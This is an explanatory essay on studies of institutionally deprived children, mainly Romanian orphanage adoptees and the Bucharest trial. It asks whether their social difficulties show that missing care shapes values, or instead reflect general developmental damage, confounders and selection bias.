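# Separating missing social input from general developmental damage in studies of deprived children

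## What did deprived children lack, and what else happened to them?

Institutional deprivation is early rearing in an orphanage or similar institution that fails to meet some or all of a child's needs. Psychiatrists and psychologists began to study its effects in earnest around the Second World War, in the foundling homes, hospital wards and residential nurseries of Britain and the United States. They returned to the subject after 1989, when families abroad began to adopt children from Romania's state orphanages. Many of these children grew up socially unusual. Some seemed indifferent to everybody, and others would willingly walk off with a stranger. People cite such children in arguments about where human values come from, and therefore about whether an AI system could acquire those values without anything like a human upbringing.

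Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The children missed a particular kind of social input, meaning a specific experience with other people, such as a stable caregiver, comfort when distressed, or conversation.
2. They grew up caring less, or differently, about other people.
3. Nothing else about the children or their treatment explains the difference.
4. So people need that social input to acquire normal human values.

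Values here are what a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from what the person can understand or do. Whether anyone has measured these children's values is a separate question. But even if their values were abnormal, the argument depends on the doubtful assumption that nothing else explains the abnormality. The same children were often hungry, ill, frightened and slow to develop. They may have suffered general developmental damage, meaning broad impairment of brain, body or cognition that would disturb many abilities regardless of what social experience was missing.

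Language is a rough parallel. A child whom nobody speaks to will not learn to speak, and a child with severe brain damage may not either. We can conclude from the first case that children learn language by hearing it, but from the second only that speaking requires a working brain. The orphanage evidence is hard to interpret because the children may resemble either case, or both.

### The dispute over maternal deprivation

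The modern form of the claim goes back to John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who later founded attachment theory. In *Maternal Care and Mental Health*, a 1951 report on homeless children for the World Health Organization, he argued that a young child who goes without a warm, continuous relationship with a mother or permanent substitute may suffer lasting harm to character. Simon (1951), reviewing the report, listed the typical features of such children, beginning with "no capacity to care for people" and including deceit, stealing and a curious lack of concern about everything. This is very nearly a claim about values. Yet Simon also quoted the report's conclusion that the development of these children is "almost always retarded—physically, intellectually and socially", so the rival explanation, general developmental damage, was there from the start.

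Some of Bowlby's evidence came from an earlier study of 44 young thieves seen at a London clinic between 1936 and 1939. Bowlby compared their case histories with those of 44 children who did not steal, as van der Horst recounts in *John Bowlby and ethology* (2009). Bowlby considered fourteen of the thieves "affectionless", and twelve of them had gone through long separations from their mothers, compared with only two of the children who did not steal. But because the study started with children already in trouble, it cannot show how many separated children turned out well.

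The New York psychologist William Goldfarb, whose work particularly impressed Bowlby, used a better design. *Effects of Psychological Deprivation in Infancy and Subsequent Stimulation* (Goldfarb, 1945) compared fifteen children who had lived in an institution since early infancy, and were about to move to foster homes at about age three, with children who had lived in foster homes throughout. The groups were matched on age, sex, age at the start of substitute care and length of dependency. The institution children's mothers had, if anything, held better jobs, so a poorer family background can hardly explain the later differences. While still in the institution, the children were behind the foster group in intellectual performance, vocabulary and language, and were more withdrawn with the examiner, but they were similar in motor coordination and social maturity. Seven months after the move,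 they were still behind on the mental tests, and their social maturity had dropped below average while the foster group's had risen. Goldfarb thought that institutional routine had supported the children's social competence, which declined once the routine stopped.

Goldfarb summed up the evidence as generalised retardation in all aspects of personality. That is a little strong, since the children had normal motor coordination. Still, Goldfarb set out to study the effects of psychological deprivation and described something close to general damage. Hunger is not an obvious cause, because the New York institutions Goldfarb studied had an excellent programme of preventive medicine, but the programme itself added to the deprivation. Van der Horst notes that, to stop infection, staff kept each baby in a separate cubicle and came in only for a few hurried moments to feed and change it. The babies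 therefore had little to look at, as well as no mother.

The psychoanalyst René Spitz ran into the same difficulty when he compared babies in a foundling home with babies whose imprisoned mothers looked after them in a prison nursery. The foundlings did far worse. Teaching notes from Columbia University describe them as prone to disease and not walking or talking properly at two to three years old. According to the same notes, the prison nursery had open cots and a lively atmosphere, while the foundlings lay in shielded cots with little chance of social contact. In 1955 the psychologist Samuel Pinneau also criticized Spitz for refusing to say where and when the observations took place, giving inconsistent numbers of children, using a developmental scale of doubtful validity, and not allowing for differences in race, culture and social class between the groups.

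Critics could blame the shielded cots and cubicles for some of the harm. Casler (1961), in *Maternal Deprivation*, argued that sensory deprivation (too little to see, hear and touch) could account for much of what others had attributed to the loss of a mother. Yarrow (1961), also titled *Maternal deprivation*, reviewed the same literature and found that the less individual stimulation children received, the more delayed their development tended to be. The few studies of children with several caregivers, including those in Israeli kibbutzim, did not show that the arrangement was necessarily harmful, which counts against the idea that a child needs one exclusive mother.

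Yarrow also proposed that the harm has different causes at different ages. In the first months, before an infant has come to know and prefer its mother, losing her mainly means losing stimulation; later, the loss of that particular person does the harm. This makes Casler's rival explanation harder to separate from Bowlby's. Much of what a small baby sees, hears and feels comes from whoever looks after it, so taking away the caregiver also takes away much of the stimulation. A study could in principle give a lonely baby more to look at, or a baby in a bare room more company, and see which helped, but neither Spitz's comparison nor Goldfarb's did this.

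In 1972 the British child psychiatrist Michael Rutter said that the term "maternal deprivation" had been useful but that researchers should now abandon it. His main reason was that it covered too many different experiences, whose effects varied too much from child to child. An infant who never had anyone to become attached to is in a different position from a toddler who loses a parent, or a child who has a devoted parent but nothing to play with. Researchers would have to study these experiences separately.

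### What came with the missing care in Romania

The Romanian institutions of the 1980s were an extreme case of this problem because children lacked nearly everything at once. They had no stable caregiver, little conversation or comfort, and poor food. They spent much of their time in cots, with few things to handle or explore. The children who later reached Britain weighed on average 2.4 standard deviations below the British mean when they arrived, and more than half were below the third percentile. Many had respiratory or intestinal infections and skin disorders. Researchers reconstructed the children's development at arrival with the Denver scale, a checklist of milestones such as walking and first words. The average quotient was 63, where 100 is normal for age, and three-fifths fell in the severely retarded range.

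Chronic stress is also very likely in a small child who is hungry or in pain and has nobody to turn to. Some children may also have had a disability before they entered an institution. Any of these could disturb social behaviour, but they do not all compete with the missing-care explanation in the same way, so treating them all alike as "other factors" leads to mistakes.

### Confounders, co-exposures and mediators

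A diagram of the claim would have an arrow from missing care to later social behaviour. Each rival explanation adds arrows, and what a researcher can do about that explanation depends on where those arrows go.

A disability present from birth can be a confounder, a prior difference that affects both which children suffer deprivation and how they turn out. Parents may be more willing to place a disabled child in an institution, and the disability can also affect the child's later behaviour directly. If these two effects fully explain the link between institutional care and later behaviour, the missing care had no effect, and the child would have developed the same way at home. Researchers can break the link between disability and the care a child receives by assigning children to different kinds of care at random, as the Bucharest trial in *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*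 did, or by studying a place where admission had little to do with the child's condition.

The institution may itself cause hunger as well as deprive children of care, and both can affect their later behaviour. Hunger is then a co-exposure, a second harm that occurs together with the missing social input. Random assignment to foster care does not separate the two effects, because a child who moves to a foster family may well get better meals along with a new caregiver. A larger sample does not help either if every child who lacked a caregiver was also hungry. If institution children scored ten points worse on some social measure, the data would fit equally well whether missing care accounted for all ten points, hunger accounted for all ten, or each accounted for some. To separate the effects, a researcher has to find children who were exposed to one harm without the other, such as well-fed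 children without stable caregivers, or children from the same institutions who differed in how badly nourished they were.

Missing care may cause the outcome through stress and cognitive delay, which would make them mediators, or steps on the causal path. When nobody soothes a frightened baby, the baby stays frightened, and long exposure to stress may alter how it develops. When nobody talks to a child, its thinking may fall behind, and a child who understands less of what is going on may behave oddly with other people.

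Analysts usually adjust for any variable that might explain a result, which hides some or all of the effect of missing care when that variable is a mediator. Suppose missing care lowers a child's IQ by 20 points, each lost IQ point lowers the score on the social measure by half a point, and missing care has no other effect. Missing care then lowers the social score by 20 × 0.5, or ten points. An analyst who compares deprived and non-deprived children with the same IQ will find no difference in their social scores and wrongly conclude that care has no effect. For simple linear effects, the total effect is d + a × b, where d is the direct effect of missing care on behaviour, a is its effect on the mediator, and b is the mediator's effect on behaviour. Adjusting for the mediator removes a × b and leaves only d.

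Researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passes through a mediator, such as IQ or stress, and how much takes some other route. The analysis gives separate estimates for a, b and d. These are trustworthy only if nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, an unmeasured genetic condition that lowered IQ and also made children socially awkward would make it look as if low IQ caused the awkwardness.

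*Deprivation-specific psychological patterns* (Rutter, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, 2010) reports that head circumference, a rough index of brain growth, had a significant indirect role in the link between institutional deprivation and the children's later problems. If that is right, deprivation caused part of the harm by affecting the growth of the brain as a whole.

A finding of this kind does not undermine the claim that the institution harmed the children, and it is compatible with the missing care having done the harm. But it weakens the further idea that children acquire their values from what caregivers show them, as they acquire French from people who speak French. Care might matter in the way iodine does. A child without iodine may grow up with a damaged brain and disturbed behaviour, but nobody concludes that values come from iodine. The argument about values holds only if the missing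 experience mattered because of what it would have taught the child, or what the child would have come to care about through it. Showing that missing care causes abnormal behaviour does not establish this, however well the study deals with confounders.

These influences are also hard to separate in practice, because the same variable can be either a result of missing care or a separate problem. Richter (2004), in *The importance of caregiver-child interactions for the survival and healthy development*, points out that inadequate care can lead to malnutrition, stress and illness that nobody notices in time. A sick infant who loses its appetite, for example, needs someone to coax it to eat. The paediatrician Harry Bakwin saw something similar at Bellevue Hospital in New York, where infants on high-calorie diets wasted away and gained weight only after they went home. When the hospital encouraged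 nurses to cuddle the babies and invited parents to visit, deaths among infants under one fell from 30–35 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Other things on the wards may also have changed, but this before-and-after comparison suggests that undernourishment can result from missing care as well as occur alongside it. Stress can likewise come from cold, pain or infection as well as from having no one to turn to.

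### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

The collapse of the Romanian regime in 1989 allowed Rutter to study deprivation with an unusually clear beginning and end. The English and Romanian Adoptees study (ERA) enrolled 165 children who came from Romania to families in England between February 1990 and September 1992, aged 43 months or younger on arrival. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that 144 of them had been raised in institutions; others came straight from their biological families. The comparison group was 52 UK-born children who had been placed with adoptive families before the age of six months and had no history of early deprivation.

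The researchers saw the children at 4, 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25, when 164 of the original 217 participants remained. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* compared the characteristics at age 15 of those who stayed and those who dropped out, and found no evidence that dropout was selective.

Much of the study's value comes from how children entered and left the institutions. Most entered in the first weeks of life, and the mean age at entry was 0.34 months, or about ten days. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* treats this as a reason to doubt that they were admitted because of visible handicaps. Almost no children left before the regime fell, so the institutions had not been losing their healthiest children to adoption. *Do natural experiments have an important future*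 concludes that these facts essentially remove selection bias and reverse causation, the possibility that a child's problems led to the deprivation. "Largely remove" would be safer, since many disabilities are not visible at ten days.

The researchers can also compare the Romanian children with one another, because their stays ranged from about one month to 43 months and, for most, the length depended chiefly on how old they were when adoption became possible. The drawback is that nearly all of them entered at birth, so length of deprivation and age at adoption are almost equal. A child deprived for thirty months, for example, was also adopted at about two and a half.

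The best-known result of this comparison is a threshold at about six months of institutional deprivation. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, the 64 Romanian adoptees with less than six months of deprivation did about as well as the UK adoptees, and the raised risk of lasting difficulties fell almost entirely on the 101 with more. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes the same threshold in cognitive, neurodevelopmental and mental health outcomes across all ages.

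On another measure, outcomes seem to worsen more gradually with age at arrival, although the youngest arrivals were again close to the UK group. When the researchers counted problems in seven areas at age six, 78 per cent of the UK adoptees had none. Among the Romanian children, the figure was 70 per cent for those who arrived before six months, 44 per cent for those who arrived between six and 24 months, and 24 per cent for those who arrived later. Some children therefore had no measurable problem in these areas even after two years or more in Romania.

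The step at six months is good evidence against the explanation that the children's difficulties came from disabilities they had at birth. If that were so, the early arrivals should have had the same difficulties, since they had entered the same sort of institution at the same sort of age. The step is much weaker evidence about which part of the deprivation did the harm, because a child who stayed past six months had more months without a caregiver and also more months of bad food, infection and lying in a cot. Infants begin to form attachments to particular people at around seven months, so the step might mark the point at which missing a caregiver starts to matter. Six months might equally be about as long as an infant's brain can go short of food, or of stimulation, and still recover fully. The ERA researchers could not study the children while they were still in Romania, so they had to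 work out afterwards, from such things as body weight on arrival, which of these harms had mattered.

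## Which findings in these studies are about values at all?

The six-month threshold in ERA concerns cognitive, neurodevelopmental and mental health problems. A child may have all of these and still care a great deal about other people. The argument about values depends on value-relevant outcomes, which are traits or behaviour that we can reasonably take as signs of what a person cares about, such as guilt, sharing or concern for others. Studies of deprived children include fewer such outcomes than one might expect.

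### IQ, attention and social behaviour

The ERA researchers identified four difficulties that seemed typical of children who had spent a long time in Romanian institutions: cognitive impairment, inattention and overactivity, quasi-autism, and disinhibited social engagement. They called these deprivation-specific psychological patterns. Researchers disagree about how distinctive the combination is. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues (2011), who included Edmund Sonuga-Barke of the ERA team, did not yet find the evidence for a "postinstitutional syndrome" convincing. Even if these four problems did form a distinctive syndrome, we would learn little about values from it.

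Cognitive impairment means a low score on an IQ test, which measures skills such as vocabulary and reasoning. Researchers assess inattention and overactivity by asking parents, teachers or the young people themselves about fidgeting, distractibility and acting without thinking. Neither problem is a value, though either can make a child look uncaring.

Quasi-autism is autistic-like behaviour that often lessens with age. The ERA researchers confirmed it with a standard interview about the child's development and a session in which an examiner tries to draw the child into play and conversation. Hrdlicka and Dudova (2013) report in *Controversies in autism* that 16 of the Romanian adoptees showed the pattern. The rate was 9.2 per cent among institution-reared adoptees with an IQ of at least 50 and zero among the UK adoptees. A quarter of the affected children had lost the features by age 11.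 In a Dutch sample, 13 of 80 Romanian adoptees scored in the autistic range on a rating scale. Such scores reflect trouble with conversation, friendship and reading other people. A girl who doesn't see that her playmate is upset won't comfort him, but she may care once somebody explains.

Disinhibited social engagement, which means being over-familiar with strangers and not wary of them, looks more like a matter of values. ERA interviewers scored it from parents' accounts of whether the child was too friendly with strangers, asked them intrusive questions or failed to notice social boundaries. A child can do all of this and still be devoted to her adoptive parents, so the behaviour does not show that she loves nobody.

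Over-friendliness is not itself a measure of not caring, and the evidence on whether over-friendly children are also callous is mixed. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinical sample of 20 children with attachment problems. Fifteen had both disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment disorder, in which a child does not seek comfort or respond to it, and all 15 showed callous-unemotional traits. None of the five who were only over-friendly did. The sample is tiny, however, and in the ERA study parents rated over-friendly children as more callous, both at age 15 and in adulthood.

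Two recent reports from the Romanian studies also deal with social behaviour and attention. Rodriguez (2026) linked professional help in childhood to better autism and ADHD outcomes among the ERA adoptees, although the problems were very persistent. ACAMH's *Early deprivation is linked to long-term social communication difficulties* describes a follow-up of the Bucharest trial whose outcome was difficulty with social communication.

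Conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, theft, deceit and serious rule-breaking, comes closer because it involves harm to other people. But the diagnosis is based on what a child does, whatever the reason. A boy may hit his sister because he does not mind hurting her, or because he loses his temper and regrets it later. Callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others) are closer still, almost a description of someone's values, but researchers usually have to infer them from a questionnaire.

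### Not caring, not understanding and not controlling oneself

A mother might answer "not at all true" when a researcher asks whether her son apologises after hurting someone. He may not care, he may not realise that he has hurt anyone, or he may be so impulsive that he runs off to do something else before he thinks to apologise. Three boys could get the same score for these three reasons, but only the one who does not care lacks the value in question.

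The problem remains when researchers watch children instead of asking about them. *I Should but I Won't: Why Young Children Endorse Norms of Fair Sharing but Do Not Follow Them* used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split something with a person who has no say.

Some of the children chose how many of their own stickers to give to another child, then said how many a child in the same position should give. By comparing the two, the researchers could distinguish children who did not know the sharing norm from children who knew it and kept the stickers anyway. But a child who knows the norm and keeps the stickers may not care enough about the other child, or may be unable to resist the stickers.

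In *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, Burkart and Rueth (2013) tested ordinary children aged two to five with games that researchers had designed for monkeys and apes. They attributed the children's failures to the games' demands on attention, not to a lack of goodwill. Attention is one of the abilities that long institutional deprivation most often impairs, so formerly institutionalised children might look selfish in such a game for the same reason.

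Children adopted from institutions may also understand less of what other people think. *False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children* compared 40 children adopted from institutions, 40 adopted from foster care and 40 living with their birth parents. In a false-belief task, a child has to work out what a mistaken person will do, such as someone who did not see a toy being moved. The institution group scored lower than the birth group, even after allowing for verbal ability. Almost half of the institution group performed below chance. The foster group did not differ reliably from either group. A child with this difficulty could easily get a low score for empathy without being indifferent to other people.

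### Callous-unemotional traits in the ERA study

Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, asked whether callousness and antisocial behaviour can occur separately. Shortly after the follow-up at age 15, they posted the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits to the families. Parents or young people rate its 24 statements from 0 (not at all true) to 3 (definitely true), so totals range from 0 to 72. The researchers had usable data from 135 parents and 117 young people.

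The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.574, so each predicts only about a third of the variation in the other (0.574² ≈ 0.33). Kumsta and colleagues could not say which to prefer. Parents see how a teenager treats people but have to guess at the feelings behind it, while teenagers know more about their own feelings but may not want to admit to the bad ones.

Some of the statements are about effort, such as working hard, rather than about other people, and a distractible teenager may do badly on those for reasons unrelated to kindness. Distractibility cannot fully explain the high scores, though, because parents also rated the high scorers as more callous, with an average of 17.9 on that part of the inventory compared with 5.2 for the others.

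To assess conduct disorder, the researchers interviewed parents and young people about behaviour between the ages of 11 and 15. A diagnosis required at least eight of 21 symptoms and behaviour that interfered with family life, school or ordinary activities. On the parents' ratings, three of the 22 high scorers had conduct disorder (13.6 per cent), compared with four of the other 98 (4.1 per cent). On the young people's own ratings, one of the 25 high scorers had it, compared with five of the other 91. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant link when they used the full range of scores and allowed for IQ and ADHD.

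Of the 22 teenagers who scored high on the inventory, 19 were not seriously antisocial, which is good evidence that a high score can occur without serious antisocial behaviour. But there were only seven cases of conduct disorder, so the result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. On the parents' ratings, the odds of conduct disorder were 3.7 times as high among high scorers, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 18, which is consistent with either no association or a very strong one. The pattern isn't limited to deprived children. In a large British survey that Kumsta and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of children with high callous-unemotional traits had no conduct disorder.

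Oppositional defiant disorder, a milder diagnosis for hostile and disobedient behaviour, overlapped with high callousness scores when parents did the rating, but not when the young people rated themselves. Parents may see something their children miss, or parents worn out by arguments may be inclined to rate a child as callous too.

Kumsta and colleagues concluded that callous-unemotional traits can develop as a result of institutional deprivation, but their analysis does not show this. They defined a high score as one in the top fifth of their own sample, so a fifth of the children would have scored high even if all of them were kind. They also compared high scorers with low scorers, not Romanian adoptees with British ones.

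The closest test of the effect of deprivation was a comparison of how long high and low scorers had spent in institutions. The difference was not significant (P = 0.08), meaning that if length of stay had nothing to do with the traits, chance would produce a gap at least this big about eight times in a hundred. This does not show that length of stay makes no difference. With groups of 22 and 98, a difference would have to be as large as two-thirds of a standard deviation for a study to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Average length of stay is also the wrong thing to compare if most of the harm sets in at around six months, as the other ERA results suggest, because a child who stayed for 30 months might then be no worse off than one who stayed for 12.

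The high scorers had a lower mean IQ than the rest (88.7 compared with 98.2, P = 0.02), and more of them had ADHD (P = 0.004). They were no more likely to be depressed or anxious, or to misuse alcohol or tobacco. So the teenagers who looked most callous would also be expected, on average, to have more trouble following what was going on and stopping to think. They may also have cared less, but the inventory cannot establish whether they did. A simple adjustment for IQ would not settle the question either, because missing care may itself have lowered their IQ.

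Other ERA analyses support the same conclusion. Pasalich and colleagues report that, among adoptees with at least six months of deprivation, parents' ratings of their children's callousness were associated with quasi-autism but not significantly with cognitive impairment. Parents also rated adoptees with a deprivation-specific pattern as more callous than those who had spent as long in institutions without developing one. The young people's own ratings showed no such difference. If missing care had affected values directly, we might expect some adoptees to be callous but have no other problems. There may be some, but in the parents' ratings callousness tended to accompany other problems.

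### Callousness after other kinds of care

Pasalich and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, published between 2004 and 2022, of callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits in people who had lived in institutions, residential homes, foster care or with relatives under a formal order. They selected these studies from 3,075 records. Half concerned foster or kinship care, fewer than a quarter concerned institutions alone, and five used the ERA sample.

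On average the traits were higher than in the general population, but how much higher depended on who rated them. Other researchers have suggested cut-offs for elevated traits on the inventory that Kumsta and colleagues used, 21 for parents' ratings and 24 for young people's self-ratings. The ERA average was above the cut-off on parents' ratings (26.1) but below it on self-ratings (20.4). Two of the other samples, maltreated boys in Israel and adolescents in residential care in Spain, were below the relevant cut-off but still well above the average for ordinary young people.

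Higher scores after alternative care do not show that the care, or the loss of a parent, caused them. Many foster children were abused or neglected before they entered care, and no study had a good measure of the traits from that time. Most studies also did not adjust for general behaviour problems. One of the better comparisons found higher scores in fostered adolescents than in adolescents living with their birth families, even after adjusting for age, sex, IQ, the mother's education and single parenthood, but these adjustments do not account for earlier maltreatment. In the Bucharest trial, which avoided this problem by assigning children at random, those who stayed in institutions were more likely than fostered children to have very high scores at age 12.

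Only two of the studies looked at length of stay, and neither found a significant association with the traits. This is weak evidence against the idea that missing care causes callousness, even though more missing care might be expected to cause more callousness. One of the two was the ERA comparison, which had only a small group of high scorers. The other was a Spanish study of foster care, where a longer stay could mean more years with a kind and stable family and so might reduce callousness. Pasalich and colleagues suggest that the quality of care may matter more than the time spent in it, which seems likely, though neither study measured quality.

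There is also some doubt about what a high score means in these children. Some may have learned to shut off their feelings after trauma, so that a callous manner hides distress. In a sample of American adolescents about to leave the care system, those who scored higher on an unemotional, carefree trait were more likely to have been arrested. But after the researchers allowed for other risk factors, these adolescents were less likely to have assaulted anyone with a weapon. This pattern would be odd if the trait were simply a lack of concern for other people.

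### Experiments on empathy, trust and sharing

A more direct approach is to give children something of value and see what they do with it. Few researchers have done this with formerly institutionalised children, and related experiments have produced mixed results.

The most recent evidence on empathy comes from the Czech Republic. Winnette and Abramson (2025), in *Behavioral problems, dissociative symptoms, and empathic behaviors in children adopted in infancy*, studied children aged six to nine who had been adopted before 15 months. Straight after birth, 24 of them had gone to good-quality state institutions and 23 to foster families. Years after they had left the institutions, the first group scored lower for empathic behaviour than 25 children who had always lived with their biological parents. However, the institution group also had more behaviour problems and more dissociative symptoms,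 such as seeming cut off from their surroundings, and either could make a child respond less to someone else's distress. The institution group differed clearly from the foster group in behaviour problems, but not in empathy.

In an American experiment reported in *To trust or not to trust*, Pitula and colleagues (2017) had 86 young people play a trust game at about age 13. Of these, 53 had been adopted from institutions, on average by age one, and 33 had never been adopted. In each round the player could share coins with a different anonymous peer, who might send back a larger number or keep them. The researchers also offered a computerised lottery with the same choices and odds, to distinguish distrust of people from dislike of risk. The comparison group put more into sharing than into the lottery, and kept sharing at much the same rate even when peers let them down. The adoptees, particularly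 those adopted after their first birthday, put less into sharing than into the lottery and quickly adjusted to how the peers behaved.

A player who shares in a trust game hopes to get more back, so the choice depends largely on what he expects of other people, and declining to share is not necessarily selfish. Pitula and colleagues suggest that the adoptees may even have judged their partners more accurately. Expecting strangers to cheat is an unusual belief, but someone who holds it can still care about strangers as much as anyone else does.

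Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*. They studied 31 Chinese adults in their twenties who had lost one or both parents to AIDS, some of whom they had first recruited in orphanages and group homes. The orphans trusted their partners more often than 32 controls from the same villages did. After a computer game in which other players appeared to leave them out, the orphans trusted in 75.5 per cent of rounds and the controls in 57.7 per cent. After a version in which everyone joined in, the figures were 64.2 and 55.8 per cent.

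The rules make the choice hard to interpret. A player who kept the stake ended the round with 10 points. A player who handed it over got 20 if the partner shared and nothing if not. The computer had set the partner to share half the time, so the average was also 10. Trusting therefore did not lower a player's average score, and it always left the partner better off. The orphans may have been generous, hopeful or fond of gambling, and we cannot tell which without a lottery for comparison. Unlike the American adoptees, many of them had presumably lived with their parents for some years first.

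Children whose own families mistreated them can be unusually generous too. In *Getting less than their fair share*, Keil (2019) had children aged 9 to 16 play a game with two other players, who were computer programs. Each player got nine virtual slices of pizza per round and chose how many to put on a shared plate. The computer increased the shared amount by half and divided it equally among the three players, so each slice a child gave up brought back only half a slice. The 99 maltreated children gave more than the comparison children, whether their partners were cooperative, selfish or a mixture, and this held after Keil accounted for psychiatric symptoms and problems with peers. Keil suggests that the maltreated children were trying to prevent hostility. If so, their high cooperation scores came more from fear than from concern for the other players.

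Keil also checked that the children understood the game. Of 408 recruits, 79 got more than one of nine questions about the rules wrong, and Keil left them out of the main analysis. About 46 per cent of those excluded had been maltreated, compared with 30 per cent of those kept. The result was similar when Keil included most of the excluded children, but in a study without such a check, some of the apparent difference in values could be a difference in how well the children understood the rules.

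The dictator game is a better test of concern for others, because the recipient cannot give anything back. Chen, Zhu and Chen (2013), in *Family Income Affects Children’s Altruistic Behavior in the Dictator Game*, played it with 469 four-year-olds in rural China, many of whom had parents who had moved to the cities for work. The children whose parents had moved away gave about as many stickers as those whose parents were at home. Children from poorer families gave more. Children left behind by migrant parents usually have a grandparent or other relative to look after them, so the comparison between the two groups is evidence about the absence of parents, not the absence of any stable caregiver.

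Comparable experiments with children from institutions are rare, and none seem to test moral judgement, such as whether these children think hurting someone is worse than breaking a school rule.

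## Were the children already different, and does random assignment settle it?

Even if a perfect measure showed that deprived children care less about other people than most children do, the difference might date from before the deprivation. Every child in an adoption study entered an institution, survived it and left with a family, and at each step these children may have differed from the children who did not.

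### How selection can mislead

*Adaptive Behavior in Slovak Children with Intellectual Disability in Institutional Care* reports that disabled children are over-represented in institutions worldwide. Some of the children in these studies would therefore have had difficulties wherever they grew up. Families are also less likely to adopt or foster children with more severe problems, so these children stay in institutions longer. Where this happens, the children with the longest stays will do worst even if the institutions do no harm.

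Parents' problems can also make children different before they enter an institution. *Mentalizing and Attachment From Infancy to Young Adulthood* describes 42 young adults who had left a Greek institution for adoptive families, mostly as toddlers. Twenty had entered it because their mothers were in serious social and economic difficulty. The other 22 had mothers with an intellectual or physical disability, a mental disorder or a drug addiction. Children can inherit a tendency to some of these conditions, and drugs can harm them before birth.

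Drinking in pregnancy can impair a child's attention, learning and social judgement, so it could also produce much of what people attribute to missing care. Fox News' *Fetal alcohol disorders common in adopted foster kids* describes a review of 33 studies of children in care or adopted from orphanages, most of them in Russia or the United States. In the most reliable studies, 6 per cent of the children had fetal alcohol syndrome, which causes slow growth, a small head and distinctive facial features. Almost 17 per cent had some disorder on the wider fetal alcohol spectrum.

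Selection happens again when children leave. In the late 1960s the psychologist Barbara Tizard began following children from residential nurseries in London. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) recounts that children adopted between the ages of two and four did best on nearly every measure, and those who stayed in the nurseries did worst. But the nurseries did not usually release redheaded children for adoption, or children whose mothers had mental health problems. Red hair is unlikely to affect how a child turns out, but a mother's illness may well, so the children who stayed could have been at higher risk from the start.

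Some children never reach a study because they die first. Infant mortality in communist Romania rose to 27 per 1,000 live births, the highest in Europe, and the rate inside the institutions was probably higher still. If 100 babies enter an institution, 20 of them frail, and ten of the frail ones die before anyone can adopt them, frail children make up a ninth of the survivors instead of a fifth. If frailty also leads to later problems, the survivors will look healthier than the group that was admitted. Deaths therefore tend to make deprivation look less harmful than it was, which is the opposite of the effect of disabilities that children had before admission.

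### What the Romanian adoptions can rule out

In Romania many parents gave up children who had nothing wrong with them. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu wanted a larger workforce, so his government banned abortion and contraception and deducted a "celibacy tax" from the pay of women who had too few children. Many women had babies they did not want or could not afford to raise. Zeanah and colleagues report that more than 170,000 children were living in state institutions by the 1989 revolution. Poverty and government policy explain a large share of these admissions, so living in an institution is weaker evidence of a health problem for a Romanian child than it would be in most countries.

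The ERA children were about ten days old on average when they were admitted, which supports the same conclusion. But a woman who was poor and did not want to be pregnant may have eaten badly or drunk heavily while pregnant, and any resulting damage may not be visible in a newborn.

The children's progress after adoption is better evidence. Three-fifths of them had scored in the severely retarded range on arrival, but *English and Romanian Adoptee study*, a page by the Nuffield Foundation, which helped fund the study, describes the usual psychological improvement in an adoptive family as huge. Moving to a new home would not make a child with a fixed brain abnormality catch up, so whatever was holding most of these children back must have depended on where they were living.

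This reasoning covers only the problems that went away. *Developmental Catch-up, and Deficit, Following Adoption after Severe Global Early Privation* (Rutter, 1998) also reported lasting deficits, which are the ones people cite in arguments about values. A child could recover from hunger and neglect but still be affected by exposure to alcohol before birth.

Doctors can look for the facial features of fetal alcohol syndrome, but many children with milder alcohol damage have normal faces. The six-month threshold is a more useful check, because alcohol damage is permanent and should also have affected the children who arrived before that age. Alcohol could explain the lasting problems only if the mothers of the children who stayed longer had also drunk more. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it, because the length of stay depended mostly on a child's age when the regime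 fell.

Researchers disagree about how much selection remains. Rutter and colleagues wrote that the children's move to England was free of the usual selective biases of admission and discharge. Zeanah and colleagues, who were already running their own study, listed bias in who gets adopted as a flaw of all earlier studies, including ERA. Both have a point. Adoption had not removed the healthy children from the institutions before 1989, but once the borders opened, foreign families could take only a fraction of the children and presumably preferred those who looked well. The Nuffield Foundation describes the 165 ERA children as a random sample, but they were all adopted, so they provide no direct evidence about the children who were not.

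If adopters picked the healthier children, ERA probably understates the harm the institutions did. Selection could also bias the results in the opposite direction within the study, because adoptions continued until September 1992 and earlier visitors might have passed over a child who left that year.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project (BEIP) assigned children to foster care or institutional care by lot, so the choices of parents and adopters did not determine which children received which. The psychiatrist Charles Zeanah and the psychologists Charles Nelson and Nathan Fox set it up at the invitation of Romania's secretary of state for child protection, who was considering alternatives to institutions. It began in April 2001 and remains the only randomised trial comparing foster care with institutional care.

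The researchers screened 187 children in all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children. Eligible children were no older than 31 months and had spent at least half their lives in an institution. Doctors examined and measured the children, and the researchers excluded 51 on medical grounds, including genetic conditions such as Down syndrome, definite signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, and microcephaly (defined as a head circumference more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean). *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the researchers also excluded children who were about to be adopted.

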